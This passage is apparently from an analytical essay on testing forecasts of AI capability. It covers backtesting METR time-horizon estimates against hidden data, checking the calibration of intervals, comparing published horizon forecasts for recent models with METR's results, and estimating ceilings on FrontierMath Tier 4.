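1. Choose models that are well within the range of the full data, so that the hidden quantity is known fairly accurately.
2. Write down the method in advance, including the curve, any priors and which models to use.
3. Hide all the data beyond a cut-off.
4. Estimate the hidden quantity for each model, with a 95% interval, from the remaining data only. Task difficulties must also come from the remaining data.
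5. Make a second estimate with a naive rule, for example that the recent trend will continue.
6. Compare both estimates with the hidden values, and count how many of the 95% intervals contain them.
7. Repeat the test with other cut-offs.

The cut-off should put the weaker models as far beyond the longest remaining tasks as the strongest models are beyond the longest tasks in the full suite. Suppose evaluators want to check an estimate of 75 hours from a suite whose longest task takes 30 hours. The estimate is 2.5 times the length of that task. A model with a 5-hour horizon has the same ratio if they remove every task longer than 2 hours. With a slope of 0.6, each model would succeed on about 63% of the longest tasks it is tested on. METR's suite has very few tasks close to 30 hours, so the evaluators should also remove some of the tasks just below 2 hours, or the check will be easier than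 the real estimate.

Checking the intervals takes more cases than evaluators usually have. If 20 independent intervals each have a 95% chance of containing the hidden value, there is a 74% chance that at least 19 of them will. If each has only a 90% chance, there is still a 39% chance that at least 19 will. Intervals for different models are also not independent, because the models attempt the same tasks. Larger errors are easier to detect. In the backtest of accuracy ceilings for Qwen3-8B, later scores exceeded the estimated ceiling 27% of the time instead of the expected 5%.

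Very wide intervals pass this test easily, so width matters too. One standard score adds the width of a 95% interval to 40 times the distance by which the interval misses the hidden value. Lower scores are better.

The test would not detect a systematic error in the human times, because such an error would change the estimate and the hidden value by the same factor. Random errors in the human times make METR's intervals too narrow. If the intervals should be 14% wider, as ErnestScribbler found, and they leave out no other source of error, METR's 95% intervals contain the true horizon about 91% of the time.

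### Why a successful test is not proof

METR (2026) and Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves by leaving out whole families of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 families into five groups, fitted each curve to four of them and predicted the results on the fifth. One of their measures was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Because the families left out covered much the same task lengths as the families kept, these tests show how well a curve fills the gaps between tasks but give little evidence of how well it continues past the longest one.

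Hiding all the tasks above a cut-off is a stricter test, but the result can depend on the cut-off. Difficulty hardly changes between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, so an analyst who hid everything longer than 2 minutes and extended a straight line would have badly underestimated how often models succeed on 30-minute tasks. A straight line would have worked well for an analyst who looked only at tasks longer than 30 minutes, but neither result shows what happens on tasks that take 100 hours.

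A method can also fail when the models change. Pairwise judging of transcripts worked for most of the models in its main test but failed on the first reasoning models.

A test with hidden data uses tasks that already exist, but someone still has to write the tasks beyond the real ceiling. METR points out that the population of tasks behind its suite is not well defined, so reasonable extrapolations to tasks that take months or years could give quite different trends. One suite of month-long tasks might contain only projects that a person can do alone, while another might include projects that need a team. The same model could have very different horizons on the two suites, and both could be correct.

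### Forecasts of METR's results

Forecasts made before a measurement exists are a harder test, because nobody can adjust the method to fit the answer. In February 2026, a forecaster estimated METR's time horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex from ten other benchmarks. They used IRT to put the models on one scale, then used eight earlier models to convert that scale into hours. Opus 4.6 came out far ahead, mainly because of its very high score on ARC-AGI-2, the hardest benchmark in the set. The forecaster suspected the developers had published their most flattering scores, and guessed 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.25 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

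Google then published results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also did very well on ARC-AGI-2. Adding this one model made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and SWE-Bench Pro look harder, and GPT-5.3-Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus 4.6. Ho and colleagues described this weakness of linked scales for new benchmarks.

After a correction in March, METR's estimates were 12 hours for Opus 4.6 (95% interval 5.3 to 66) and 5.8 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex (95% interval 3.2 to 14.3). Both of the forecaster's guesses were inside these intervals, but a guess of either 6 or 14 hours for both models would have been too. The forecaster's first calculation, which put Opus 4.6 far ahead, matched METR's order better than the calculation that used more data.

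Forecasts for Claude Mythos Preview differed much more. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, fitted the logarithm of METR's time horizons to an IRT score based on developers' own benchmark results. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant's blog post, used Anthropic's version of the Epoch index instead. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post on the forum LessWrong, converted the jump in the index into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon and applied them to Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours.

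| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Donahue | about 16 h | 2.7 h |
| *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* | 40.3 h | 5.5 h |
| *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* | 87 h | no forecast |
| METR's result for an early version | above 16 h | 3.1 h |

METR's 50% result is in effect right-censored at 16 hours, so it can't show whether 40 or 87 hours was closer, and it is very weak evidence against 16 hours. The forecast of 87 hours is also uncertain because the estimate for Opus 4.6 is uncertain. Adding the same 2.86 doublings to both ends of METR's interval for that model gives a range of 38 to 480 hours.

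The 80% horizon was short enough for METR to measure. Donahue's forecast was close and the consultant's was 77% too high. The comparison isn't fair to either forecast, because METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview and the forecasts were for the version Anthropic announced in April. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, by the same consultant, cites an AISI analysis that found a substantial gap between the two versions on some cyber tasks. The consultant also lowers the forecasts there to 33.8 and 4.6 hours, because Anthropic had recalculated its index from fewer evaluations.

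A close fit to earlier models did not make a forecast reliable. The consultant's line had an R² above 0.99 and Donahue's had 0.977, but their forecasts differed by a factor of 2.5. Donahue also fitted six curves to all 19 models with METR results, and the forecasts ranged from 7.7 to 27.1 hours. A cubic curve fit best but gave the lowest forecast, which METR's result suggests was much too low.

### A stricter test of the same forecasts

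Donahue estimated the typical error at 9% to 32% by leaving out one model at a time. For most models left out, the data still included both weaker and stronger ones, so this again mainly tests how well a curve fills gaps. For a harder test, we can use Donahue's published table to fit a straight line to the 13 models released by August 2025 and predict the six released later. In this test, the naive rule starts from GPT-5's 3.4 hours and doubles the horizon every six months.

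| Model | Line through all 13 models | Same line without GPT-4 | Naive rule | METR's estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.3 h | 4.9 h | 5.0 h | 3.7 h (2.3–6.6) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.1 h | 6.4 h | 5.0 h | 3.7 h (2.3–6.5) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.4 h | 6.9 h | 5.1 h | 4.9 h (2.7–10.7) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.0 h | 8.1 h | 5.5 h | 5.9 h (3.2–14.4) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 6.4 h | 11.2 h | 6.8 h | 5.8 h (3.2–14.3) |
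| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9 h | 14.5 h | 6.8 h | 12.0 h (5.3–66) |

With all 13 models, the median error is 11%, compared with 25% for the naive rule. Without GPT-4, a 2023 model with an unusually low index score, the median error is 40%. An analyst could defend either choice, and Donahue's preferred fit leaves out the older models. The second step of the protocol matters because someone who already knew the answers could easily choose the version that beats the naive rule.

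The test is also too easy, because the index scores come from a calculation that included later models. A forecaster in August 2025 would have had different scores, and the February forecasts show how much one new model can change them. Every forecast in the table falls inside METR's intervals, so the intervals don't help to choose between the methods.

Trend forecasts can fail as well. In January 2026 Cotra expected the longest horizon at the end of the year to be 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Within weeks, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 reached half of Cotra's figure, and by November leading models could finish tasks about a working week long, at the top of Cotra's range.

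### A limit for one model and a limit for AI

FrontierMath Tier 4 shows how an estimate can be right for one model and soon wrong for AI as a whole. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Later that year, GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of the 48 problems in each of two runs, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Together the runs solved eight, so four problems were solved twice and four only once. Chao's estimator then gives

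$$8 + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{4^2}{2\times 4} = 9$$

solvable problems, or 19% of the tier. Two runs are very little data, and Chao's estimate is a lower bound. But suppose 19% really was the most GPT-5 Pro could achieve with those tools and a reasonable number of attempts. Further runs of GPT-5 Pro could confirm or refute that, and the scores of later models could not.

If 19% had been treated as a limit on AI, models would have passed it within months. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% in early 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI rounds to 98%, on a revised version of the tier.

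Better software can also raise scores above an estimated limit before a better model does. According to AgentWiki, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, a system that coordinates AI agents, scored 48% on Tier 4, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 19% by itself. A ceiling estimated from runs of Gemini alone would have applied only to that setup.

To forecast the best score of any future model, an analyst has to predict what developers will build, and one model's results contain almost no information about that. Sometime before September, traders on Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* thought the best score by the end of 2026 would most likely be between 60% and 70%, and they gave a 4% chance to 90% or more. The result was far from what they considered likely, although one surprise doesn't show that they were badly calibrated.

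### Which checks need new data

Evaluators could run most of the tests that involve hiding data on records they already have. METR could hide the long tasks in its suite, and AISI could hide the later part of its 50-million-token runs, without running any model again. For any benchmark with private questions, evaluators can also check whether memorised answers have raised a score. On Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the 20 problems that only Epoch could see and 25% of the 28 that OpenAI had access to, which is the opposite of the pattern memorisation would produce.

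To check an estimate beyond the hardest task or the largest budget, evaluators need to run the same model on harder tasks or for longer, because existing records can't show whether the estimate is right. METR has done this once on a small scale. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. METR said at the time that it did not believe the upper end. On the larger suite it introduced in January 2026, the estimate was 4.9 hours and the upper end of the interval fell to 10.7 hours. The March correction also affected the second figure, so the agreement between the two estimates may be partly luck, but the extra tasks supported METR's doubts about the upper end.

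Running the April version of Mythos Preview on the suite that Kinniment and colleagues used in November could show which forecast, 16, 40 or 87 hours, is closest, if the suite has enough tasks of about those lengths.

Creating new tasks is especially expensive when the goal is to measure high reliability. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly graded. If 2% were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.
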